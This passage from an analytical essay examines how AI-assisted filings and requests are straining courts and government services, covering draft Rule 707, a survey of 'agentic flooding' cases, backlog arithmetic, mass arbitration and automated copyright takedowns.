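During those years the pandemic ended and ChatGPT appeared. Federal pro se cases rose by about half between fiscal 2023 and 2025, with most of that growth coming after the interviews. The proposal would let self-represented people file electronically unless a court order or local rule forbids it. A court that bars them from its system would have to make reasonable exceptions or accept documents another way, such as by email.

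This may still be a good rule. Courts that already allow electronic filing reported less paper to handle, and judges could bar individuals from the system. But the research behind the rule describes courts when they had far fewer pro se cases. The committees could use the comment period to ask the same court staff whether their answers have changed.

A proposed rule about AI itself has fared worse. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had been studying AI for three years when it reported in May. One of its concerns is that a party could present an AI system's conclusion in court without an expert to explain whether the system is reliable. For example, Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence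 Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

The committee's draft Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would hold such evidence to the standards for expert testimony. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether an expert should always be required. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but did not recommend it for adoption. The Standing Committee sent it back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then planned an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360 reports that the committees are also struggling to define AI.

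U.S. Courts' *Pending Rules and Forms Amendments* still lists Rule 707 for December 2027 but warns that dates can slip. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule was more than three years away. The rulemaking calendar supports that estimate, because drafts of the rules that could take effect in December 2028 came out in August 2026, and none of them is about AI. Unless the committees use the faster procedure, the earliest date for a national rule on AI is December 1, 2029. The chance of one taking effect before then is below 5%.

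### Eighty-four surges in demand

Government bodies other than courts have more ways to respond, and Schmitz and colleagues have published the broadest survey of their responses. They define "agentic flooding" as a surge in requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a public service. They count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

They searched 12 countries, from Estonia to Brazil, and 13 areas of government in each. A language model listed 2,288 services that AI might be flooding. After a first check by a person, one model researched each service online and another criticized the result. A person then decided whether to include it. The model fees came to about $200. A case had to meet three conditions:

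- AI could plausibly make that particular service easier to use.
- Demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
- A government source or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Officials attributed the surge to AI in 58 of them, and in the other 26 only outside sources did. Courts and legal services accounted for 19 cases, more than any other area. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, and both changes occurred in half. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

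Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't prove AI caused these surges. They included only services that seemed to be affected, so they had no comparison group. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released. Changes in policy or the economy could also have raised demand.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would have to account for many officials independently making the same mistake. But the officials may not have reached their views independently, since they read the same news. And a manager with a backlog has a reason to blame chatbots instead of a staff shortage. The study could also miss real cases, because officials can often recognize AI in a long letter, but an online form filled in by AI looks like any other.

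Schmitz and colleagues think the services most exposed in the near term are those that offer people money but have complicated applications, because the effort of applying has kept demand down. The strain is worse if the law requires an office to process every submission. Courts and tax offices fit this description, and the more serious cases include Dutch objections to property valuations and civil claims in Britain and South Korea. A fixed limit, such as one tax return per person a year, reduces the danger.

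By these criteria, disability benefits are more exposed than patents, because patent applicants already pay substantial fees. But the criteria come mainly from theory and earlier surges, and nobody has yet tested how well they predict flooding by AI.

Governments had responded in 56% of the cases. Schmitz and colleagues expect them to rely on friction, meaning fees, limits per person, compulsory appointments and similar barriers that make submitting harder. A government can often add friction during a surge, as Japan's did when it used internet addresses to block some submissions to an energy consultation, while replacing a computer system can take years. But friction deters people who are poor or unused to computers the most, so the fastest response often makes access less equal.

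So far governments have added friction less often than this argument suggests. They did so in 14 cases (17%), redesigned the service in 13 (15%) and introduced AI tools in 21 (25%). The redesigns were small, and most of the AI tools handled only one step, such as analyzing public comments. Governments may still add friction more often if demand keeps growing.

Fees can also take much longer to put in place than other kinds of friction, because they often require a new statute or, at the US patent office, a two-year procedure. An office can act much faster when its own managers have the power to limit submissions.

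Schmitz and colleagues recommend three preparations that could make friction less necessary:

- Audit public services to find the ones most exposed to flooding.
- Develop a digital identity strategy for those services, so that an office can enforce limits per person and fill in information it already has.
- Have lawyers establish which responses are legal.

The audit and the legal review are cheap enough to start immediately. If an office discovers during a surge that it needs a new statute to charge a fee, the fee will probably come too late. Digital identity takes longer to introduce and solves fewer problems. It wouldn't shorten a 4,000-page letter, and it would do little about a data company that sends one request to every town.

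### A correction sized to old data

To see the effect of delay, suppose a court can handle 105,000 cases a year. Filings start at 100,000 and grow by 15% a year.

| Year | Filings | Backlog at year's end | Cut needed to match capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 115,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 2 | 132,250 | 37,250 | 21% |
| 3 | about 152,000 | about 84,000 | 31% |
| 4, without a new rule | about 175,000 | about 154,000 | 40% |
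| 4, with a 30% cut | about 122,000 | about 102,000 | A further 14% |

After three years the backlog is about 84,000 cases, and a new case waits nearly ten months. The court then adopts a rule, based on year three's filings, that cuts filings by 30%. That cut would have been almost exactly right in year three, but in year four it leaves about 122,000 filings, which is still above capacity, so the backlog keeps growing.

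If the same rule had taken effect at the start of year one, the backlog after four years would be only about 19,000. But the rule would have kept out 34,500 cases in the first year, when the court had only 10,000 more than it could hear. Some of the excluded cases would have been good claims that the court had time to hear. The same rule can therefore exclude too many cases or too few, depending on when it takes effect.

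Total filings in the federal courts have never grown nearly as fast as 15% a year, but some kinds of case have grown that fast. Federal pro se cases rose by 15% in fiscal 2024 and 32% in fiscal 2025. New social court cases in the German state of Hesse rose by 19% in 2025. If growth stopped after year three, the 30% cut would bring filings down to about 106,500, and the court could nearly keep up.

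The court could also increase its capacity. In the Los Angeles experiment, AI saved reviewers enough time to handle about 35% more cases. If the whole court became that much more productive in year four, it could handle about 142,000 cases. Together with the 30% cut, this would reduce the backlog by about 19,000 cases that year. Filings would exceed capacity again in year six, so the court would have gained two years to find a better solution.

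A court can avoid some of this problem by making a rule easy to revise. For example, its rules could let the chief judge set page limits every January, using the latest data on filings and waiting times. But judges might tighten the limits whenever they were busy and forget to relax them. It would help if each limit expired automatically after a year, because the judge would then have to justify renewing it.

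### The case for waiting

Kerr thinks courts should generally wait until a technology has settled before they adjust the law to it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) makes a similar argument about legislatures and agencies. Dickinson thinks general law, such as the rules on fraud, negligence and contracts, can already deal with most harm done with new technology. Lawmakers who write a special statute have to guess how the technology will develop, and large companies may influence the result. He prefers broad standards such as reasonableness, because judges can apply them to facts that nobody foresaw.

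One of his examples is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law from the 1980s against breaking into computers. It also punishes people who exceed their authorized access. Once nearly everyone used computers, prosecutors could read this to cover anyone who broke an employer's rules about using a work computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected that reading, partly because it would have made millions of people criminals.

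This is a good example of a statute that outlived the conditions it was written for. It is weaker evidence for Dickinson's claim that courts adapt the law well, because lower courts disagreed about the wording for years and the Supreme Court took more than three decades to settle what it meant.

The Florida trial courts' disclosure requirements and the Fifth Circuit's proposal on AI-assisted filings were both short-lived, which supports the case for waiting. The slow procedure for Rule 707 also exposed problems with its wording before judges had to apply it.

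Waiting also does harm, and people already disagree about how much. Some commenters told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that there was no problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. A similar dispute arose over deepfakes, realistic AI-made forgeries. The committee thought the existing rules had dealt adequately with forged evidence for years, but some experts considered this too cautious, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. A count of convictions that relied on unexamined AI evidence would help show how much harm waiting does.

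### The case against waiting

Brookings' *As technology races forward* (2024) argues that AI is leaving governments less time to respond. It says Congress is too slow, so agencies should take the lead, because they have experts and can act under broad instructions from Congress. The article criticizes two Supreme Court decisions for making it harder for agencies to do this. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) required clear authorization from Congress before an agency regulates a matter of major economic and political importance. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of a vague statute.

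The Brookings argument is mainly about the dangers of advanced AI, and it is weaker when applied to caseloads. Agencies still have a lot of control over their own procedures. In 2025, for instance, the patent office began refusing most patent challenges, without any new statute. *Loper Bright* matters more when an agency wants to control demand by reinterpreting a vague statute, since a judge may now prefer another reading.

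Supreme Court cases can be too slow, as the one on Google's location data was. Trial judges are much faster, but other judges don't have to follow their decisions.

Amendments to federal court rules due to take effect on December 1, 2026 were published for comment in August 2024, about 27 months earlier, according to U.S. Courts. In Shah and Levy's samples, the share of federal complaints flagged as AI-written tripled between 2024 and 2025 and had risen again by early 2026. A rule written on that schedule and based on the 2024 figure would have been out of date before it took effect.

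AI's abilities changed even faster. The best pass rate on the Legal Agent Benchmark more than tripled in five months of 2026, and 27 months is more than five times as long. The rate can't keep tripling, because it can't exceed 100%, but AI could easily go from failing most legal assignments to passing most of them while a committee is writing a rule.

These figures support both sides, because a court that waits may act too late and a rule about what AI can do may soon be wrong. Nobody has systematically compared how well early and late rules worked, so the evidence is mostly individual examples.

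The law can probably adjust faster when a rule doesn't require a prediction about AI. Whether an AI system's output is reliable enough for a jury depends heavily on the system, which is a good reason to wait before setting detailed requirements. A 30-page limit requires no such prediction, because a judge needs just as long to read 80 pages whichever program wrote them. Florida's rule on signatures doesn't require one either. Dickinson should have little objection to such rules, since they are general and don't single out a technology.

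His advice to let courts adapt the law suits discovery much better than records requests. Only a legislature can change the fixed deadlines for records requests, and it may not return to the subject for many years.

A legislature that wants to act while AI is still changing could give its law an expiry date. A limit on bulk records requests passed in 2027 might lapse in 2030 unless lawmakers voted to keep it. This would prevent a mistake from lasting for decades, but it would also make a useful law easier to lose. The patent office already faces this risk because its power to set fees has an expiry date.

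## What happens when the balance is not restored

If a correction comes too late or not at all, the court or agency still has to deal with the extra submissions. Five outcomes are likely, and several can occur at once in the same court or agency.

| Outcome | What gives way | Who tends to gain | Who tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queues grow | Speed | Whoever benefits while nothing is decided | People who need an answer soon |
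| Review weakens quietly | Attention to each case | Whoever won the first decision | People with good appeals |
| The right becomes narrower or more expensive | The right itself | Defendants and taxpayers | Everyone who used it, including those who always had |
| Disputes move elsewhere | The public courts' role | Whichever side masters the new forum first | People with nobody to guide them |
| Both sides automate | Human judgment | Large senders and large recipients | People whose cases are unusual |

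### Queues

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Justice Department, reviews the decisions of immigration judges. Between September 2024 and December 2025, its pending appeals rose by 58% to almost 250,000, according to SCOTUSblog (2026). The workload had grown while the number of people deciding cases had fallen, so AI may have played no part.

A long queue most discourages the people who most need the money or the decision, regardless of how strong their claims are. Suppose a worker and an insurance company are each owed $3,000 and must wait three years. At 5% interest, the delay costs the company about $410. If the worker has to borrow at 30% to pay the rent, the delay costs the worker about $1,630, and an offer of $1,400 today is worth more than the full amount in three years. Employers and landlords who expect a long wait can make such offers even when they would certainly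 lose in court.

Delay can also attract weak claims. People who seek asylum in the United States can generally stay while they wait, so those with weak cases benefit from a slow system. The same delay keeps applicants with strong cases apart from children still abroad for years. In 2018 the asylum office went back to interviewing the newest applicants first, partly to discourage weak claims.

Court backlogs don't necessarily shrink on their own. Abramowicz (2026), in *Law's Cost Disease*, gives the example of India, where some judges hear more than 30 cases a day and 27 million cases were pending in 2016. Adding court capacity may also bring in more cases. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, cites research on American highways, where new lanes attract about enough traffic to fill them within roughly five years. Unlike a car trip, a lawsuit requires a dispute, but many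 people have disputes they never take to court.

### Lighter review in unrelated cases

A court can spend less time on each case to avoid a backlog. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang 2011) presents a way to measure how this affects results.

In February 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear 56,000 cases from the Board of Immigration Appeals. The Board let single members uphold deportation orders without giving reasons. More people lost, and a larger share of them appealed to the federal courts. About three-quarters of these cases were first heard in areas covered by two regional appeals courts, the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Caseloads in both rose by more than 40%, while those in the other circuits changed comparatively little.

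Huang left out the immigration cases and measured how often appeals judges overturned at least part of a trial court's decision in ordinary civil cases, such as contract and copyright disputes. He compared the two flooded circuits with nine others. Immigration appeals bypass the trial courts, so the surge could not have changed the quality of the civil cases that reached the appeals judges.

| Civil appeals | Second Circuit | Ninth Circuit |
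|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate, 1999–2001 | about 10% | about 13% |
| Change three years into the surge | −3.8 points | −3.9 points |
| Change where everyone had a lawyer | −4.8 points | −4.5 points |
| Change where everyone had a lawyer and the federal government was not a party | −6.0 points | −3.6 points |

In the circuits flooded with immigration appeals, about four of every 100 people who appealed a civil case lost when they would previously have won something, apparently because of those unrelated appeals. Reversal rates in the other circuits stayed roughly flat.

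An earlier crisis supports this reading. By the spring of 1998, five of the Second Circuit's 13 seats were empty, and its reversals had fallen. They recovered soon after the Senate filled four of the seats. Politics probably doesn't explain these changes, because the share of judges appointed by Democrats rose both when the seats emptied and when they filled.

The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. Only two courts were flooded, and standard statistical methods tend to overstate precision when so few groups are affected. Huang also couldn't tell how the change came about. Busy judges may uphold more decisions because, as one judge had warned, upholding a decision takes less time than reversing it, which requires a carefully researched opinion. They may also reject more arguments on the ground that a lawyer failed to raise them earlier.

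Fewer reversals don't necessarily mean more mistakes. An appeals judge with little time may be right to trust a trial judge who spent weeks on the case, and Huang warns that forcing overloaded courts to review more strictly could introduce new errors. But nobody chose the change, and hardly anyone seems to have noticed it. People kept filing civil appeals at about the same rate. The Supreme Court looks for circuits that state different legal standards, but these circuits stated the same standards as before and applied them more leniently. Huang calls differences in how circuits apply the same standard "silent splits."

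Patent examiners also grant more patents when they have less time. Lack of time could also be changing decisions in federal trial courts that have many new pro se cases. Vermont's federal court would be a good place to look because it has had a surge of immigration cases. A researcher could check whether judges there began to decide unrelated civil cases differently, though the court is so small that only a large change would show up.

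### Narrowing the right

A government can also restrict the right that people are using, for example by raising fees or banning frequent filers. In February 2026 the Justice Department issued a new rule for the Board of Immigration Appeals. According to *Comment from Former Appellate Immigration Judges* (2026), the Department used criticism of the Board's caseload and management to justify reconsidering its role as an appeals tribunal. The former judges reply that a meaningful appeal is essential to due process. The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies' *Comment on BIA Appellate Procedures IFR* (2026) argues that the rule is unlawful. If the Board again disposes of appeals quickly and with little explanation, more people may turn to the federal courts, as they did after 2002. That would also burden people with unrelated civil appeals.

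Illinois narrowed a right after it turned out to be far more expensive than expected. A 2008 law lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle, a hamburger chain whose workers had scanned their fingers to see their pay records, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 people. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one payment. At $1,000 each, White Castle's total would be at most $9.5 million.

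Most people would probably accept that correction. The legislature kept the right to sue and changed only the sum. It also acted within 18 months, perhaps because the figure was absurd and the companies were well organized. Benefit claimants and people who request public records are less likely to get such a careful amendment.

### Mass arbitration

Disputes can also leave the courts altogether, and sometimes they come back. Many companies require customers and workers to take complaints to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge. The same contracts usually ban class actions, which let one person sue on behalf of many. Under the *Discover Bank* rule, California's courts often refused to enforce these bans. The US Supreme Court overturned that rule in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a case that began over $30.22 in sales tax charged on a phone advertised as free.

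Few people will arbitrate over $30. Companies could therefore promise to pay most of the fees for each case, which made the contracts look fair and cost the companies very little as long as few cases were filed.

From about 2018, law firms began to recruit thousands of clients online and file all their arbitration claims at once. DoorDash, a food delivery company, faced claims from 6,250 couriers who said they should have been classed as employees. At $1,900 per case, it owed about $12 million in fees before an arbitrator had heard any of them. It refused to pay, and in 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate more than 5,000 of the claims. Uber lost a similar dispute in 2022 over claims from 31,000 customers, which could have cost it $91 million in fees. Amazon received about 75,000 claims from owners of its Echo speakers, and in 2021 it stopped requiring arbitration and let customers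 sue.

Other companies kept arbitration but changed the terms. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Mass Arbitration Rules, Backs California Class Actions* lists test cases that had to finish before the rest could start, penalties for frivolous claims, and not paying. Verizon's arbitration agreement allowed only ten similar claims at a time. In 2022, a federal judge calculated that the last of more than 2,500 customers might wait 156 years, and refused to enforce the agreement.

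Arbitration providers also adjusted. In January 2024 the largest, the American Arbitration Association, introduced a flat opening fee of $11,250 for a mass case, split between the two sides. Fees for individual cases are charged later, and only if those cases go ahead. This removed much of the pressure on companies to settle at once. Courts disagreed about how to treat companies that don't pay their arbitration fees. In California, a business that misses a 30-day payment deadline risks losing its right to arbitrate. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2025 but excused innocent delays. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled in 2024 that a judge could not force Samsung to pay about $4 million in fees for the claims of some 50,000 customers.

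Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, moved their customers' disputes to a new provider, New Era ADR, which offered businesses protection from mass arbitration. An arbitrator would decide a few test cases and apply the results to everyone else, including people who had taken no part in them. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce these terms. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Holds Arbitration Agreement With Certain Mass Arbitration Protocols Unenforceable* (2024) reports that the judges called the rules "dense, convoluted and internally contradictory". MSK's *Heckman v. Live Nation* points out that the terms were also unfair because the company could appeal an order to change its behavior, but a customer who was refused such an order could not appeal.

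The court's second reason was that the Federal Arbitration Act, the law behind *Concepcion*, doesn't protect mass procedures of this kind. According to Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Criticizes Mass Arbitration Models*, that would let California apply its old *Discover Bank* rule to them. Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024), which takes the side of business, argues that the decision is narrow because it rests on New Era's unusual rules. That argument is convincing for the first reason but less so for the second, which could apply to other systems that decide many claims together. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2025.

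Bleemer explains in *Live Nation-Ticketmaster's Online Mass Arbitration Program Is Tossed by the Ninth Circuit* that the ticket buyers could now go to court and ask to sue as a class. Thirteen years after *Concepcion*, they could again pursue the kind of lawsuit that arbitration clauses were meant to prevent.

The law firms did all this with advertisements and online forms, mostly before ChatGPT. AI can now check whether each person qualifies and write a claim that fits their facts, so a firm could profitably organize 200 people instead of 20,000. The same tactic could be used in any procedure where one side has promised to pay for each case. Companies can respond faster than courts or legislatures because they can rewrite a contract overnight.

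### Automated takedown notices

The fifth outcome has already happened in copyright enforcement. Under a 1998 US law, a copyright owner can notify a website or search engine that it is hosting or linking to an illegal copy. A service that promptly removes the material is protected from lawsuits over it, and the person who posted it can object with a counter-notice. The procedure suited people who wrote letters about particular files, but owners soon had software that found copies and sent millions of notices.

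In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield checked a random sample of 1,826 takedown requests from more than 108 million sent over six months in 2013, mostly to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of them, the material was clearly not the work the sender was trying to protect, which implies about 4.5 million such mistakes in the full set. Another measure, covering 28.4% of requests, counted features that raised doubts, such as a vague description of the work or a use that the law might allow. Doubtful requests aren't always wrong, so the true error rate lies somewhere between the two percentages.

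Urban and her colleagues also interviewed companies that receive takedown notices. Many small services still had people read each one. The largest processed them automatically because no staff could keep up, and some gave big copyright owners tools to remove material directly. Users rarely sent counter-notices, partly because they feared being sued.

The volume has grown enormously since then. By late 2024, copyright owners had asked Google to remove more than 10 billion links from its search results. YouTube's Content ID system, which compares every upload with files that owners have supplied, made about 2.2 billion claims in 2024. In the first half of 2021, when YouTube reported 722 million claims, users disputed about 3.7 million and won about 60% of those disputes. At least two million claims, or about 0.3% of the total, were wrong, but nobody knows how many of the undisputed claims were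 wrong too.

Automated copyright enforcement has worked well for film studios and for YouTube, which could hardly function if people had to judge billions of uploads. It works badly for someone who shows ten seconds of a film in order to criticize it, because software recognizes the copied scene more easily than the reason for copying it. In 2007, Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Universal Music had it removed. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit ruled that copyright owners must consider whether a use is lawful before they send a notice, but that an honest belief that it is unlawful is enough, even a mistaken one. This makes careless automated notices hard to punish.

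### The hopeful version of automation

Abramowicz thinks that cheaper legal work could instead let more people have their cases heard in court. He starts from what the economist William Baumol called "cost disease". Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did 200 years ago, so concerts become more expensive relative to goods that factories make ever more cheaply. Law seems to have the same problem. Between 2001 and 2023, US consumer prices for legal services rose about 22% more than prices in general. Expensive trials also give people a reason to settle, which may be why trials have become so rare.

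Suppose a plaintiff thinks she has a 60% chance of winning $100,000, and the defendant puts her chance at 50%. She expects to win $60,000 and he expects to pay $50,000. If a trial would cost them $40,000 in total, both gain from settling. If AI cuts that cost to $8,000, settling would save them less than the $10,000 gap between their expectations, so they go to trial. Cheaper trials also give a defendant who is confident of winning less reason to pay to settle a weak claim.

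In Abramowicz's simulation of such disputes, 6.2% went to trial under the standard assumptions. Halving the cost of each trial multiplied that share by 2.3, so total spending on trials would rise by about 15%. Under other assumptions, the number of trials stayed the same or rose to 3.4 times its original level, and it is hard to tell which assumptions are closest to real life.

Abramowicz expected law to become much more productive, though perhaps not within a decade. That timeline already looks too cautious for research and drafting. Whether trials come back depends more on judges, because AI can prepare a cross-examination but a judge still has to hear the witnesses. Ten five-day trials a year take a judge 50 days. Twenty-three would take 115, nearly half of a working year. Without more judges, cases would back up, and Abramowicz accepts that judicial time might be a bottleneck.

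Courts could let AI decide some cases, but takedown notices give three reasons for caution:

- Error. The machine's average can be good while it fails badly on unusual cases. Lawfare describes how an AI model, Claude, answered questions from a Supreme Court argument. Justice Kagan said it had done an "exceptional job" on a difficult constitutional issue, yet such models also make confident mistakes.
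- Due process. Users could contest a takedown, but very few did. A right to appeal protects people only if they know about it and can use it without much risk, so a court that relied on appeals to catch AI's mistakes would miss most of them.
- Legitimacy. A losing party may accept a judge's decision because a person with public authority listened. Abramowicz recognizes that society may insist on human judgment however good AI becomes.

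The first two are easier to deal with than the third. A court that automated 100,000 small debt cases a year could have judges decide a random 1,000 of them without seeing the machine's answer. It would then know its error rate even if nobody appealed. Legitimacy depends on what people will accept, and they may accept a machine's ruling on a parking fine much sooner than one on custody of a child. AI could reasonably do most of the preparation in both kinds of case but decide only the parking cases, with a quick route to a human judge.

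People also need access to the tools. Curl and colleagues warn that rules against practicing law without a license may keep consumers from using AI for legal help. If companies can use it freely and their customers cannot, the balance is not restored.

### When there is no single balance

All five outcomes involve a rule that once balanced two sides. In *AI and Doctrinal Collapse*, Solow-Niederman (2026) describes a different problem, in which two bodies of law cover the same thing and the boundary between them blurs. Her example is the data companies use to train AI, which is subject to both privacy law and copyright law, though the two protect different interests for different reasons.

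Companies can then rely on whichever body of law suits them at the time. OpenAI has argued that neither copyright nor privacy law restricted its use of training data because the data was public, but it has also refused to disclose the data, saying it is confidential. When the New York Times asked for records of what ChatGPT had written for its users, OpenAI objected that this would violate the users' privacy.

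These positions are partly compatible, because every page in a collection can be public while the choice of pages remains a trade secret. Users' privacy was also a serious concern, as Solow-Niederman agrees. Her more important point is that such switching makes it hard to predict which rules will apply and favors established companies. Unlike users and little-known writers, these companies can afford to buy data from publishers or can ask millions of existing users to agree to new terms.

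Kerr's theory offers little help here. A judge might order OpenAI to hand over millions of conversations to restore copyright owners' earlier ability to prove copying, but that would leave users with less privacy than before. Protecting the users' earlier level of privacy would make copying harder to prove. Removing names and handing over only a sample gives each side part of what it wants, but restores neither side's earlier position.

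Solow-Niederman thinks blurred boundaries are sometimes a useful adaptation, as when the Federal Trade Commission built much of its work on digital privacy out of consumer protection law. She does not want perfect clarity, but she suggests borrowing from conflict of laws, the rules that courts use when the laws of two places could govern the same dispute. Judges would then have to say openly which interest prevails and why.

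### Whether the old balance deserves restoring

Even where the old balance is clear, it may not be worth restoring. Low-income Americans get inadequate legal help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to figures Chang cites. Only a small percentage of people who believe they have suffered job discrimination pursue a claim. Legislatures did not intend most victims of discrimination to stay silent, so if AI brings more of them to court with good claims, the new balance is closer to what the law was meant to achieve. The sensible response in that case is to pay for more judges.

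Unless courts get more money to handle additional claims, other people are harmed. Some of the civil appellants in Huang's study apparently lost their appeals because of immigration cases they had no connection with. Even a thousand additional good claims can leave the public worse off if the court has to hear them with the same staff and gives everyone else less attention.

Other rules should change because lawmakers counted on weak enforcement. US copyright law normally lets an owner who has registered a work in time collect at least $750 for each work copied, without proving any loss. A blogger who posted 30 photographs covered by this rule would owe at least $22,500. That may be a reasonable deterrent if owners catch very few people, but hardly if software finds every copy and drafts every lawsuit. Abramowicz suggests that judges could excuse trivial violations more often, since legislators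 may never have expected owners to enforce such rights in full.

Suppose a violation does $100 of harm and owners catch one in 20 violators. A penalty of $2,000 makes violators pay for the harm on average. If AI lets owners catch half of all violators, a $200 penalty has the same effect. Keeping the penalty at $2,000 would make the law ten times as severe without any vote on it. Lowering the penalty is better than making it harder to sue, because owners can still enforce their rights and violators pay no more on average than before.

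The same problem is more serious in criminal law. Abramowicz points out that legislatures have set some sentences very high so that prosecutors, who can't try every case, can offer a shorter sentence in return for a guilty plea. A crime might carry ten years in the expectation that most people will plead guilty and serve four. If AI lets prosecutors prepare twice as many trials, they can refuse to offer less than eight. He hopes that judges with discretion over sentences will treat the longer sentences as a new policy and decide whether it is justified, even though the wording of the law hasn't changed.
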